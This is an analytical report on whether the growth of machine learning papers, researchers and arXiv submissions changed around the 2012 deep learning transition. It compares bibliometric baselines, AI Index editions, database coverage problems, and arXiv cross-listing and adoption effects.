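# Growth of machine learning papers, conferences and researchers before and after deep learning

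## What a break in research effort would look like

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn a skill from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. For most of its history the field had many rival methods. Between about 2010 and 2015, one of them, the neural network with many layers, became dominant. This method is commonly called deep learning, and those years are the deep learning transition.

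The transition to deep learning is usually dated to a 2012 contest result. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, and from 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly competition for programs that sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. The main score was top-5 error, the share of test images for which a program's five best guesses did not include the right label. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning scores of 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017. The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It was the only deep learning entry that year, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and it beat the runner-up by about 10 percentage points. Within a year the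 vast majority of entrants had switched to the same kind of network. The organisers, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), called 2012 a turning point.

Research effort, meaning the amount of human research work done in a field, did not necessarily change in the same year as the AlexNet result. People had to notice the result, retrain and find funding, and a doctoral student who started because of AlexNet would have published little before the mid-2010s.

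Whether research effort changed pace matters to forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any cognitive task a person can. Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick, who surveyed the size of the field for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that funding, computing power and researcher-years, adjusted for quality, are a better measure of what has gone into AI than calendar years. A researcher-year is one year of work by one researcher. Tom Davidson's 2021 forecasting report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses the same idea in a thought experiment. In it, someone has lived in isolation since 1956, when AI research began, and receives only yearly updates on inputs such as researcher-years and computing power, plus the news that AGI does not yet exist. The probability that this person should give to AGI depends heavily on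 how the inputs have grown.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimates that the computation used to train notable systems doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. Growth sped up around 2010 without a sudden jump in the amount of computation, and the estimates barely change if the new era starts in 2012 instead. Human effort is harder to track because nobody keeps a register of researcher-years, so the evidence has to come from indicators, which are countable stand-ins for the work such as papers or conference attendees.

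### Exponential growth, flows and stocks

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, give the example of a field with 100 papers and 10% growth. The next year brings 110 papers and the year after that 121, so the yearly increase itself gets larger. The doubling time *k* follows from the growth rate *g*:

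*k* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

A series that grows 10% a year doubles every 7.3 years. On an ordinary chart it curves upwards, and almost any stretch of it can look like a take-off. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem because it gives equal ratios equal height. The base-10 logarithms of 100, 110 and 121 are 2.000, 2.041 and 2.083, which are equal steps apart from rounding. The series therefore becomes a straight line whose slope reflects the growth rate. A lasting change in the growth rate appears as a bend in the line, and a one-time change in level appears as a step.

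It also matters whether a series counts a flow or a stock. Papers published this year and researchers at work this year are flows. All papers ever published, or all researcher-years so far, are stocks. Under steady exponential growth, the two rise at the same percentage rate, and the stock is a fixed multiple of the flow. At 10% a year, the stock equals eleven years of current output. The historian of science Derek J. de Solla Price calculated in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) that, for literatures that double every ten or eleven years, all previous work would have taken only about sixteen years at the current pace. A stock that grows exponentially therefore always consists largely of recent work. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the last twenty years account for 60% of all academic publications. Steady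 growth of 5% a year, with no recent acceleration, would produce about the same share.

When growth in the number of papers published each year (the flow) changes, growth in the cumulative total (the stock) changes more slowly, because the total includes all earlier papers. Suppose the flow switches from 10% annual growth to 20%. The stock grows by about 11% in the first year after the switch and about 14% in the fifth. A break that is obvious in yearly counts can therefore be nearly invisible in cumulative counts at first. Forecasts that depend on total effort respond with the same delay.

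### Four hypotheses

A structural break is a date when the level or growth rate of a series changes and does not return to its earlier path. This section distinguishes four accounts of research effort around the deep learning transition.

The least dramatic account is that the number of researchers kept growing exponentially as before, while deep learning changed what they worked on. Price gives this account some historical support. He found that the physics literature grew exponentially "to a high degree of accuracy" between 1920 and 1937, years that included the arrival of quantum mechanics, and concluded that sudden advances by individuals do not noticeably disturb the growth of a subject. This support is limited because Price examined two literatures in detail and plotted cumulative totals, which he liked because they smooth the data.

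Alternatively, the growth rate of research effort may have risen permanently. In that case, success attracted students and money, which produced more success, and research effort kept growing at the faster rate, as training computation did.

A break could also be a single jump in the number of papers, after which growth resumes at its old rate. This would be expected if researchers in neighbouring fields such as computer vision adopted the new methods and began to call their work machine learning, because the supply of such researchers is finite. Price described the opposite case in physics, where the world wars caused a loss of papers, and he drew parallel curves on his chart to show the drop.

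Finally, growth may have returned to an older, faster rate after a slow spell. Muehlhauser and Sinick offer some support for this. In the database they used, the number of AI papers more than doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by only about 50% every five years until 2010. An acceleration after 2010 would still be a change in the trend, but a forecaster who had looked at the whole record would have already seen growth that fast.

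The table shows the 100-paper example under each account, with the transition beginning in year 10. The faster growth rate is 20%, and the jump adds 50% to the old level over five years.

| Papers per year | Year −10 | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old exponential continues | 39 | 100 | 259 | 418 | 673 |
| Growth rate rises for good | 39 | 100 | 259 | 645 | 1,606 |
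| Level jumps once, old rate resumes | 39 | 100 | 259 | 627 | 1,009 |
| Return to an older, faster rate | 16 | 100 | 259 | 645 | 1,606 |

After five years, a permanent rise and a one-time jump give 645 and 627 papers, a difference well within the noise of any real count. The gap becomes clear only in later years. An analyst with data up to 2015 could have been quite sure that something had happened to machine learning, but could not have told which of the two it was. A return to an older rate is hard to identify for a different reason, because it matches the permanent rise exactly from year 0 onwards. The two differ only in earlier decades, for which the counts are usually worst. So the choice of baseline period, the earlier years whose growth rate later years are compared with, can determine the conclusion before anyone runs a statistical test.

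### The baseline for science as a whole

Price is known for the rule that science doubles about every 15 years, but his figures varied with what he counted. In his 1951 paper, the physics and mathematics literatures doubled every 10 to 12 years while they grew exponentially. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) he gave 10 to 15 years for both literature and manpower, and in *The Chicago lectures* he put the growth in the number of journals at 5% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. A US National Science Foundation summary, quoted by Sinick and Muehlhauser, adds that in Price's data, measures restricted to better science and scientists doubled about every 20 years, and looser measures about every 10. A looser count of machine learning papers may likewise grow faster than a stricter one.

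Price read these curves as showing growth in the number of researchers, because he assumed that the amount published in a year is proportional to the number of people at work. More recent data fit that assumption less well. Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, found that yearly papers in the Web of Science database roughly tripled between 2000 and 2021 while the number of university researchers only doubled, so papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3. Their researcher counts cover 47 countries and their paper counts cover the whole world, so the ratio is somewhat imprecise. However, Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière, which found that individual scientists' output had not risen overall after accounting for co-authorship.

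The most careful re-estimate of Price's rule is the one by Bornmann and colleagues. They combined four bibliographic databases reaching back as far as the seventeenth century and fitted exponential curves to the cumulative number of publications. A single curve gives growth of 4.10% a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years, slightly slower than Price's rule. They then allowed the growth rate to change and let the data choose the dates, which improved the fit enormously. They describe four long phases:

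| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

After 1952, the growth of science as a whole returned to something like an older rate. It was faster than during the period of depressions and world wars, but a little slower than during the industrial revolution.

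In the last phase, from 1952 to 2018, growth continues at a single rate, with no change around 2010. If the growth rate of machine learning does change around then, a general acceleration of science probably isn't the cause, although a cumulative series would be slow to show one. The closest baseline for machine learning is probably the growth rate of the physical and technical sciences, which include computer science. That rate has been 5.51% a year since the Second World War, or a doubling every 12.9 years.

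A segmented curve with enough free parameters will also show breaks that match no identifiable event, and this weakness will matter for machine learning. Bornmann and colleagues used a statistical score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters, but it hardly differed between four segments and five. In the technical sciences, their procedure also produced a burst of 22.78% annual growth between 1793 and 1810, which they do not explain.

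Other measures give a different history. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in an earlier paper also called *Growth rates of modern science*, counted the references that papers cite instead of the papers themselves. They found three phases, with the growth rate tripling from each to the next and no slow period in between. Tijssen and colleagues mention work by Kang and others on a larger database, in which yearly output since 1800 has grown linearly rather than exponentially. Paper counts agree more closely for recent decades. Web of Science papers grew by 5.5% a year from 2000 to 2021, close to the post-war rate in the longer series, and about 5% is a reasonable working figure.

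### Why outgrowing science is not a break

Almost any count of machine learning papers since 2010 will grow faster than 5% a year, but that faster growth is not necessarily an effect of deep learning. A field that grows at a steady 10% a year while science as a whole grows by 5% doubles its share of all papers every 15 years.

Differences of that size are ordinary. Houssard and colleagues fitted exponential curves to a range of disciplines and found growth rates from 0.4% a year in molecular physics to about 15% in biochemical engineering. At 15% a year, a field doubles every five years, and a single curve can still describe it.

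Fields also rise and fall. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, studied 1.5 million papers on arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. The whole repository doubled every six years, about 12% annual growth, which is itself more than twice the rate for science. For each field they tracked its share of the yearly total, and for 66 of the 72 fields they tested, the share followed one lopsided hump, the Gumbel curve. With the peak at time α and a width β, the growth rate of the share at time *t* is

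(1/β) · (e^(−(*t* − α)/β) − 1)

This is large at first, shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the peak. A rising field therefore grows faster than the repository for years, even as its own growth slows. De Solla Price described a similar pattern in his lectures, in which new fields grow at a great rate at first and then settle to the normal one. With a permanent rise in the growth rate, by contrast, a field would be growing faster than it had in the past.

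The Gumbel pattern may not apply well to machine learning. Singh and colleagues kept only fields with a single peak at least three years before their data ended in 2018. That rule excludes fields that were still growing at the time and fields that had grown in two waves.

Even a real acceleration in the counts need not come from deep learning. Tijssen and colleagues report that China's output in the Web of Science grew by 15% a year between 2000 and 2021 and accounted for 36% of the world's growth in papers. A field in which Chinese researchers were especially active could speed up for that reason alone.

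## Counts of AI papers in bibliographic databases

Bibliographic databases hold the longest records of AI research. They list each publication's title, authors, date and usually its abstract, so an analyst can search for a subject and count the papers by year. Most published counts combine machine learning with the rest of artificial intelligence, including older approaches such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The counts are therefore only a rough measure of machine learning, especially in the early decades.

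### How a paper gets into the count

Counts of AI papers depend on which papers a database indexes and how it classifies them. *Presenting a classifier to detect research contributions in OpenAlex* (2025) compares journal publications from 2014 to 2023 that appear in both OpenAlex, a free catalogue, and Scopus, a commercial database. OpenAlex classed 95.9% of them as articles or reviews, while Scopus classed 88.9% that way. Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, combine six databases to miss fewer papers. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* reports that the merged corpus contains over 260 million publications.

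Deciding which of the indexed papers are about AI is harder. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) tried four methods on 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. The first searched titles and abstracts for any of 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords. The second, based on fields of study, compared each paper's text with descriptions of academic fields, drawn partly from Wikipedia. The third used a classifier trained on papers from arXiv, where authors tag their work by subject and volunteer editors check the tags. The fourth grouped papers that cite one another and counted a whole group as AI if most of its papers seemed to be about AI.

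| Method | AI papers found since 2010 | Share of top-conference papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 44% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv | 2.71 million | 81% |
| Citation groups | 1.73 million | 76% |

Three of the totals are close, but they consist of different papers. Together the four methods identified about five million papers, but all four agreed on only 595,000. The last column comes from a check against 88,305 papers from leading AI conferences, nearly all of which a good method should find. Even the 81% is an overestimate, because many of those conference papers were in the classifier's training data. The classifier still missed some, including a paper on optimisation algorithms from the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*,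 later trained a classifier on labels from a GPT language model. It reached 82% accuracy, nine percentage points more than the classifier trained on arXiv.

Errors like these do no harm to growth rates if they stay the same. A database that misses half of all AI papers every year still gives the right growth rate. The trouble starts when the errors change. The number of papers counted, *N*, is

*N* = *A* · *c* · *r* / *p*

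where *A* is the true number of AI papers, *c* is coverage (the share of them that the database indexes), *r* is recall (the share of indexed AI papers that the method finds) and *p* is precision (the share of papers labelled as AI that really are about AI). The growth rate of *N* is roughly the growth rate of *A* plus those of *c* and *r*, minus that of *p*. If recall rises from 50% to 80% over ten years, the count grows almost 5% a year faster than the research does. That is as much as the growth rate of science as a whole.

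Recall can drift because the vocabulary of AI research changes. Schoeberl and colleagues point out that the terms most typical of AI research in 2022 differ from those of 2012. Their classifier was trained on arXiv papers, and AI papers began to appear there only around 2010, so it would probably do worse on papers from 1995.

Coverage can also change suddenly. *Large coverage fluctuations in Google Scholar* (2021) reports that the search engine's index lost a large number of documents. Google publishes no list of the sources it covers, so outsiders can detect such a loss only by recording search results at regular intervals. An analyst who searched only once, after the drop, could not have told whether papers were missing from the index or had never been written.

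### The 2014 study and its two baselines

Muehlhauser and Sinick took their counts from Microsoft Academic Search, a free search engine that sorted papers under subject headings. Converted to annual rates, the doubling every five years from 1965 to 1995 and the 50% growth every five years from 1995 to 2010 are

2^(1/5) − 1 = 14.9%, and 1.5^(1/5) − 1 = 8.4%

The doubling time for AI papers rose from five years or less to about eight and a half years. Growth in papers classified as machine learning and pattern recognition slowed in a similar way.

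Which of these two rates is used as the baseline can determine whether later growth counts as an acceleration or a slowdown. If AI papers had grown by 12% a year after 2012, for example, that would have been faster than in 1995–2010 but slower than in 1965–1995. Over twelve years, the older rate multiplies the yearly number of papers by 5.3 and the newer rate by 2.6.

Old papers are less likely to exist in digital form, so growth before 1995 probably looks faster than it was. *An Effective End-User Development Approach Through Domain-Specific Mashups for Research Impact Evaluation* (2013) reports that Microsoft Academic Search covered only computer science until 2010, then expanded to other subjects. AI papers in other fields, such as psychology or engineering, may therefore have entered the index late or not at all.

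Data from DBLP, an index of computer science literature, also cast doubt on the slow growth in AI papers after 1995. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) counts nearly 4.9 million publications in the index. The number of publications per year in DBLP doubled between 2000 and 2005, growing 14.9% a year. In Microsoft's database, AI papers grew only 8.4% a year over the same period and held a steady share of computer science papers, so computer science as a whole must have grown at about the same rate there. Either Microsoft's database was missing a growing part of the literature, or DBLP's coverage was becoming more complete. If Microsoft's database was missing papers, growth in AI papers may not have slowed as much as the 2014 study suggests.

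Counts for recent years have the opposite problem. They are too low because databases take time to catch up. In the study's notes, a Google Scholar search for "computer science" gave 247,000 results for 2011 and 163,000 for 2012, a drop too large to reflect a real decline in publishing. Such delays probably had little effect on the Microsoft series, which the study used only up to 2010.

Muehlhauser and Sinick called their work "quick and dirty" and hoped that others would improve on it. *The coverage of Microsoft Academic* (2017) reports that Microsoft closed the search engine in late 2016, so nobody can now repeat their work exactly. The search engine's successor had faults of its own, including the wrong publication dates mentioned in Thelwall's *Microsoft Academic* (2017). Wrong dates make breaks especially hard to find because they spread a sudden change over several years.

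### The AI Index series

The best-known current count appears in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* gives about 102,000 AI papers for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024, an average growth of 8.8% a year. The count grew 6.3% in 2024. The Index team starts with English-language papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science. It then runs their titles and abstracts through the CSO Classifier, a program that matches text to a list of 15,000 computer science topics by exact wording and by similarity of meaning.

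A series that starts in 2013 cannot show whether growth changed in 2012, because it contains no earlier growth rate to compare with. Joining it to the Microsoft series does not help, because that series stops in 2010 and defines AI differently. The gap in the data and the change of definition would both fall around 2012.

Combining counts from different editions of the AI Index is no safer, because the Index switched to OpenAlex and a new classifier between its 2024 and 2025 editions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 242,290 papers for 2022, and its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives about 242,740 for 2023, which together would imply almost no growth. The 2025 edition, which applied one method to both years, puts growth in 2023 at 19.7%.

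The difference between the 2024 edition and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) is even larger. The count of AI papers for 2010 fell from 200,000 in the 2023 edition to 88,000 in the 2024 edition. Both relied on CSET, which in the meantime had changed its classifier, dropped a large Chinese database and stopped counting papers in Chinese.

| Edition | What it counts | First year | Last year | Growth per year |
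|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | English and Chinese papers, all fields | 200,000 (2010) | 496,010 (2021) | 8.6% |
| 2024 | English papers, all fields | 88,000 (2010) | 242,290 (2022) | 8.8% |
| 2026 | English papers in computer science | 102,000 (2013) | 257,890 (2024) | 8.8% |

The counts differ by a factor of two, but their average growth rates are almost the same, so about 9% a year is a fairly robust figure for the whole period. This is very close to the 8.4% that Muehlhauser and Sinick found for 1995–2010, and far below their figure for the decades before. In the 2024 edition, the number of papers per year grew by a factor of 2.75 in twelve years. It would have grown by a factor of 2.6 at the 1995–2010 rate and 5.3 at the earlier, faster rate. Judging by these averages, deep learning did not noticeably change the growth rate of AI papers.

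The averages combine slow growth before 2015 with faster growth afterward. Stanford HAI reported in 2023 that AI journal papers grew "only slightly" from 2010 to 2015 and then multiplied by 2.3 in six years, or about 15% a year. In the 2024 edition, they multiplied by 2.4 between 2015 and 2022, or 13% a year. Journal papers make up nearly all of that edition's total, so the total probably grew by less than 3% a year from 2010 to 2015, slower than science as a whole. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also finds that papers in five AI subfields grew significantly faster after 2015.

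The rise in annual growth from under 3% to 13% looks like a break in the trend, and a three-year delay after AlexNet is plausible. Changes in vocabulary are unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, because the classifier's recall would have had to double between 2015 and 2022, which is hard to reconcile with its finding 81% of conference papers since 2010. But much of the contrast comes from slow growth before 2015. Growth of 13% to 15% is about the rate of 1965–1995, so the pattern also fits a return to an older rate after a slow period.

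Counts for smaller categories vary much more between editions than the totals do. The 2023 edition shows conference papers peaking in 2019 and falling by a fifth by 2021, while the 2024 edition shows them rising by 39% in 2021 alone. The differences are larger still for machine learning. The 2023 edition lists 59,360 papers on pattern recognition and 42,550 on machine learning for 2021. The 2024 edition lists 19,840 and 72,230 respectively for 2022. The two-thirds fall in pattern recognition reflects a change in how CSET assigned papers to fields. In that scheme, each paper counts only towards the field that fits it best. The OpenAlex series allows several topics per paper and has about 184,000 papers on machine learning for 2023.

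The 2024 edition's claim that machine learning papers increased nearly sevenfold after 2015 is weak evidence of growth in research effort, because some of those papers would have counted as pattern recognition or computer vision under a slightly different rule.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that OpenAlex figures for the same year can change from one download to the next, and that the latest year is usually incomplete. The total for 2023 was about 243,000 in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, but the breakdowns by country and affiliation are less stable. The share of AI papers with no known country was 20.7% for 2023 in the 2025 edition and 39.3% for 2024 in the next, a difference Stanford HAI attributes to changes in metadata. Universities' share of papers with a known affiliation also fell from 84.9% to 68.1%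 between the two editions, which is hard to believe as a real change in one year. Any test for a break in a single country's trend has to account for such jumps. The 6.3% growth in 2024 may be a real slowdown after the burst of 2023, or the figure may rise as more papers enter the index.

### A cross-check from the Emerging Technology Observatory

*The state of global AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports about 1.2 million AI articles with English titles or abstracts from 2017 to 2022. Yearly output grew by 121% over the period, or 17% a year. CSET supplied related data for the 2024 AI Index, and as expected, both sources show fast growth after 2015.

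ETO's figure and the newer OpenAlex series cannot be measuring the same thing, because their growth rates are too different. ETO's figure more than doubled in the five years to 2022, while the OpenAlex series implies that the number of papers took nine years to double, reaching about 203,000 in 2022. If ETO's growth rate applied to the OpenAlex count, there would have been only about 92,000 papers in 2017, fewer than in 2013.

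Much of the difference probably comes from work outside computer science. ETO counts AI papers in every field, while since 2025 the AI Index has counted only those with a computer science label. Stanford HAI acknowledges that this leaves out research that uses AI methods in fields such as the social sciences. The omission is large, since *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports about 80,000 AI-related papers in the natural sciences alone in 2025, over a quarter more than the year before.

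The narrower count is arguably a better measure of research effort in machine learning. A chemist who trains a neural network to predict the properties of molecules is doing chemistry and may contribute nothing to the methods of machine learning. A count that includes such papers will grow faster when AI becomes useful to other scientists, even if the number of people who work on AI itself grows at the same rate as before. The acceleration after 2015 is therefore less impressive than it first appears.

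The growth rate also depends on the mix of subjects counted as AI. In ETO's data, the number of computer vision papers grew by 121% from 2017 to 2022, while the number of robotics papers grew by 54%, or 9% a year. A definition of AI that includes more robotics will therefore give slower growth.

### Long series with one definition

A proper test for a break needs a series that starts well before 2010 and keeps the same definition throughout, ideally from 1990 to 2025. No such series seems to exist for AI research. A few studies come close, but each measures something slightly different.

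In the longest count, *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) analysed over 227 million works in OpenAlex from 1960 to 2024. They used a language model to find the sentences in each abstract that describe the study's methods, list those methods and mark each one as AI or not. People checked the results on 911 abstracts. Classifying papers by their methods avoids a common flaw of keyword searches, which also catch papers that merely discuss AI. They found "generalized exponential growth after 2015".

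However, the study was meant to measure the use of AI as a research tool across all of science, which it acknowledges is hard to separate from the development of AI. It also left out works without a proper abstract, which probably removed more old papers than new ones. Exponential growth after 2015 is a break in the trend only if growth was slower before then.

In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) used a single list of keywords to search about 77 million Semantic Scholar papers from 1985 to 2022. The share of papers that engage with AI rose by 1,293% over that period, to nearly 9%. The number of AI papers therefore grew, on average, about 7% a year faster than the literature as a whole. If the literature grew by 5% a year, the number of AI papers grew by nearly 13%.

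That is well above the AI Index average, but the method pushes the figure up. Duede and colleagues wanted to find AI "as it is currently conceived", so they built their keyword list from recent arXiv papers. They started in 1985 because earlier AI research used different words, but research on expert systems continued after that year. A 1988 paper on expert systems could easily contain none of the keywords, and every early paper the list misses makes the later growth look steeper.

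A shorter list of search phrases misses more papers, especially older ones. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) searched OpenAlex for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" and "data science". It found 257,000 papers from 1990 to early 2022, about as many as the AI Index finds in the same database for 2024 alone. A 1995 paper on neural networks would count only if its title or abstract included one of those phrases, two of which were rare at the time. The paper warns that the choice of papers can affect its results.

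The search method can determine whether growth appears to accelerate. *When AI Classifies* (2026) compares several ways to find papers about AI in public administration, the academic study of government. With the subject labels that OpenAlex assigns automatically, the cumulative number of papers rises in nearly a straight line from 1980. With searches in Web of Science, most of the papers are recent, and growth becomes almost exponential around 2023. No publication appeared in the results of all three main approaches. The results probably differ more than they would in computer science, because public administration is a small field on the edge of AI, but the example shows why an acceleration in a keyword count needs support from another source.

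### AI's share of computer science

Muehlhauser and Sinick explain in a note that some errors cancel if one divides the number of AI papers by the number of all computer science papers in the same database. If the database overstates AI by a factor *F*₁ and computer science by a factor *F*₂, the ratio is off by *F*₁/*F*₂, which is close to 1 if the same faults affect both counts. This works for missing journals and slow indexing, but not for mistakes in deciding what counts as AI, because those change only the AI count.

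AI's share of computer science papers depends heavily on how AI is defined. In the 2014 study, about 10% of computer science papers from 2005 to 2010 were under the heading "artificial intelligence". Including the separate headings for machine learning and pattern recognition, computer vision, and natural language and speech raised the share to about 20%, though the true figure may be lower because some papers appeared under more than one heading. Both shares had been roughly constant since 1990. The AI Index puts AI at 40.9% of computer science in 2024.

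The AI Index includes machine learning, vision and language in AI, so its 40.9% is best compared with the older study's 20%. Comparing it with the 10% would suggest a fourfold increase, but a factor of about two would come from the difference in definition. The AI Index's own figure for 2013 was 21.6%, close to the older study's 20% despite the different database and method. AI's share of computer science therefore seems to have been stable from 1990 until about 2013 and to have nearly doubled in the following decade. This is better evidence of a change than the raw counts, because a general expansion of computer science cannot explain it.

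The published figures do not show how much new research effort went into AI. They imply that OpenAlex held about 472,000 computer science papers for 2013 and 631,000 for 2024, growth of only 2.7% a year. Papers not about AI numbered about 370,000 in both years. Had AI kept its 2013 share of 21.6%, there would have been 136,000 AI papers in 2024 instead of 258,000. The other 122,000 come from AI's larger share and could have several origins.

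Some of these papers come from researchers who changed their methods, for instance by replacing hand-designed image filters with neural networks. Others come from researchers who worked much as before but began to call their statistics machine learning, which helped with funding and citations. The classifier may also have added to the count, since its list of topics includes recent terms such as prompt engineering (writing instructions for language models). Stanford HAI notes that fields from hardware to human-computer interaction now contribute to AI, which is consistent with all three explanations.

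None of the studies separates real changes in research direction from relabelling, but the figures set rough limits. AI research would have grown by 2.7% a year from 2013 to 2024 if relabelling explained the whole increase in share, and by 8.8% if it explained none. If it explained half, the rate would be about 6%, only slightly above that of science as a whole. Relabelling seems unlikely to account for most of the increase, given how thoroughly neural networks replaced other methods in areas such as image recognition, but it could plausibly account for a substantial part.

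Even if no papers were relabelled as AI, the flat number of other papers suggests that AI grew largely at the expense of the rest of computer science. That would fit the least dramatic account of the deep learning transition, in which the research workforce grew much as before but changed what it worked on. The weakest part of this evidence is the total number of computer science papers. In DBLP, that number doubled between 2007 and 2019, growing 5.9% a year, more than twice the rate OpenAlex implies after 2013. If the total had grown at DBLP's rate, AI's share would have reached only about 29% in 2023 instead of 42%.

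## Submissions to arXiv

arXiv records papers as preprints on the day their authors release them, whereas bibliographic databases usually add a paper only after a journal or conference has published it. The archive opened in 1991 and held almost two million papers by the end of 2021. Cornell University hosted it until July 2026, when it became an independent nonprofit, according to arXiv's *latest news* page. Moderators check that submissions meet a basic standard, but nobody peer-reviews them.

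arXiv avoids two weaknesses of the databases. Authors choose the subject category, so identifying machine learning papers doesn't depend on a keyword list, and every submission has an exact time stamp. But one paper can appear in several categories, and the count may rise only because more researchers have started to post their work. Since late 2022, some of the growth may also come from AI-written text.

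### Categories and cross-listing

arXiv sorts papers into about 150 categories within eight broad subjects. Most machine learning papers fall under five of them. Four belong to computer science (cs): cs.LG for machine learning, cs.CV for computer vision, cs.CL for language processing and cs.AI for artificial intelligence in general. The fifth, stat.ML, is for machine learning as a branch of statistics. Each paper has one primary category, and its author can cross-list it in others, where it appears again.

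Adding up the totals for the five machine learning categories counts some papers more than once. In a typical example, *Authors and titles for February 2020*, a monthly listing for statistics, includes a paper about a platform for testing cameras that monitor a cabin. The paper's primary category is computer vision, and it is cross-listed in human-computer interaction, robotics, cs.LG and stat.ML, so it is counted three times.

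Changes in cross-listing distort growth rates, as do changes in a database's coverage. If the average paper is listed in 1.5 of the five categories at first and in 2.5 ten years later, the sum of the category totals grows about 5% a year faster than the number of papers.

Cross-listing habits have changed a great deal. For papers in statistics, arXiv's pages *Article statistics for 2007* and *Article statistics for 2012* separate primary papers from cross-listings, and the table adds the figures for 2020.

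| Year | Primary papers in statistics | Cross-listings from other subjects | Cross-listings per primary paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 710 | 143 | 0.2 |
| 2012 | 1,986 | 1,197 | 0.6 |
| 2020 | 6,243 | 11,623 | 1.9 |

Primary papers grew 18% a year between 2007 and 2020. With cross-listings included, the growth rate was 26%.

Cross-listing can also change abruptly. In June 2012, statistics received 303 cross-listings, compared with 70 in May and 116 in July, while the number of primary papers barely changed. The most likely explanation is that someone uploaded a large batch of papers, such as conference proceedings. Since this happened in the middle of the deep learning transition, a statistical test on monthly data could easily show a false break.

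A larger change came in late 2020, when the stat.ML listing fell from 906 entries in October to 481 in November. Cross-listings to statistics fell from 776 to 427 over the same month, while primary papers fell only from 548 to 529, so the way papers were cross-listed must have changed, rather than the amount of machine learning research.

Measured growth in stat.ML depends heavily on the months an analyst compares. arXiv's own listings for the category had 101 entries in January 2015 and 867 in January 2020, an 8.6-fold increase, or 54% a year. From December 2015 to December 2020, the listed number rose only from 147 to 482, a 3.3-fold increase, or 27% a year.

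The simplest remedy is to count each paper once, under its primary category. This makes little difference for computer science as a whole, for which *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 primary papers and only 15,395 cross-listings from other subjects.

### More research or more posting

arXiv itself warns that its numbers reflect how far each community deposits its work there and do not measure research output. The share of papers that authors post has the same effect as a database's coverage. Suppose a field grows at a steady 10% a year while the share posted rises from 10% to 60% over ten years. Its arXiv count will grow by about 32% a year. After that, the share can rise by at most another two thirds, and growth must eventually fall back to 10%. On a chart, this would look like a boom followed by a slump, although research effort grew at the same rate throughout.

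High-energy physicists adopted arXiv early and quickly, as they already had a system for exchanging preprints on paper. Their submissions levelled off in the late 1990s at about 8,800 a year, which suggests that nearly everyone in the field was posting. Submissions later rose to just over 9,600, helped at first by papers on the Higgs boson and on a report of faster-than-light particles, and stayed near that level until 2021. Mathematicians took up arXiv later, and their submissions began to grow very quickly in 2002, but this growth is not in itself evidence of a breakthrough in mathematics that year.

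The AI Index (2021) counts 5,478 AI-related papers on arXiv in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, a 6.3-fold increase, or 45% a year. In the database series, AI journal papers grew by 13% to 15% a year after 2015. If the total number of AI papers grew at that rate, the share on arXiv must have risen by about 27% a year and more than tripled in five years. Adoption of arXiv would then account for about two thirds of the growth in AI papers there, measured on a logarithmic scale.

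This estimate probably overstates the role of adoption. The kinds of AI research that appear on arXiv, especially deep learning, may have grown much faster than AI as a whole. The databases also cover many journals whose authors seldom use arXiv. Even so, a growth rate of 45% clearly cannot be used as an estimate of growth in research effort.

### Computer science since 1997

According to arXiv, computer science submissions began to ramp up in 2007 and overtook those in high-energy physics in 2012. They grew very fast from 2011 to 2015 and even faster after that, largely because of computer vision, machine learning and language processing. Taken at face value, this account shows that growth accelerated twice, near the start of the deep learning transition and at its end.

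However, the chart accompanying this account uses a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one, so "faster" may mean that the number of papers rose by a larger amount each year. The percentage growth may not have risen.

arXiv received 185 new computer science papers in 1997, 482 in 2000 and 1,279 in 2005. Growth from 1997 to 2005 averaged 27% a year. Extending this trend for another sixteen years gives about 61,100 papers for 2021, close to the actual number of 60,989.

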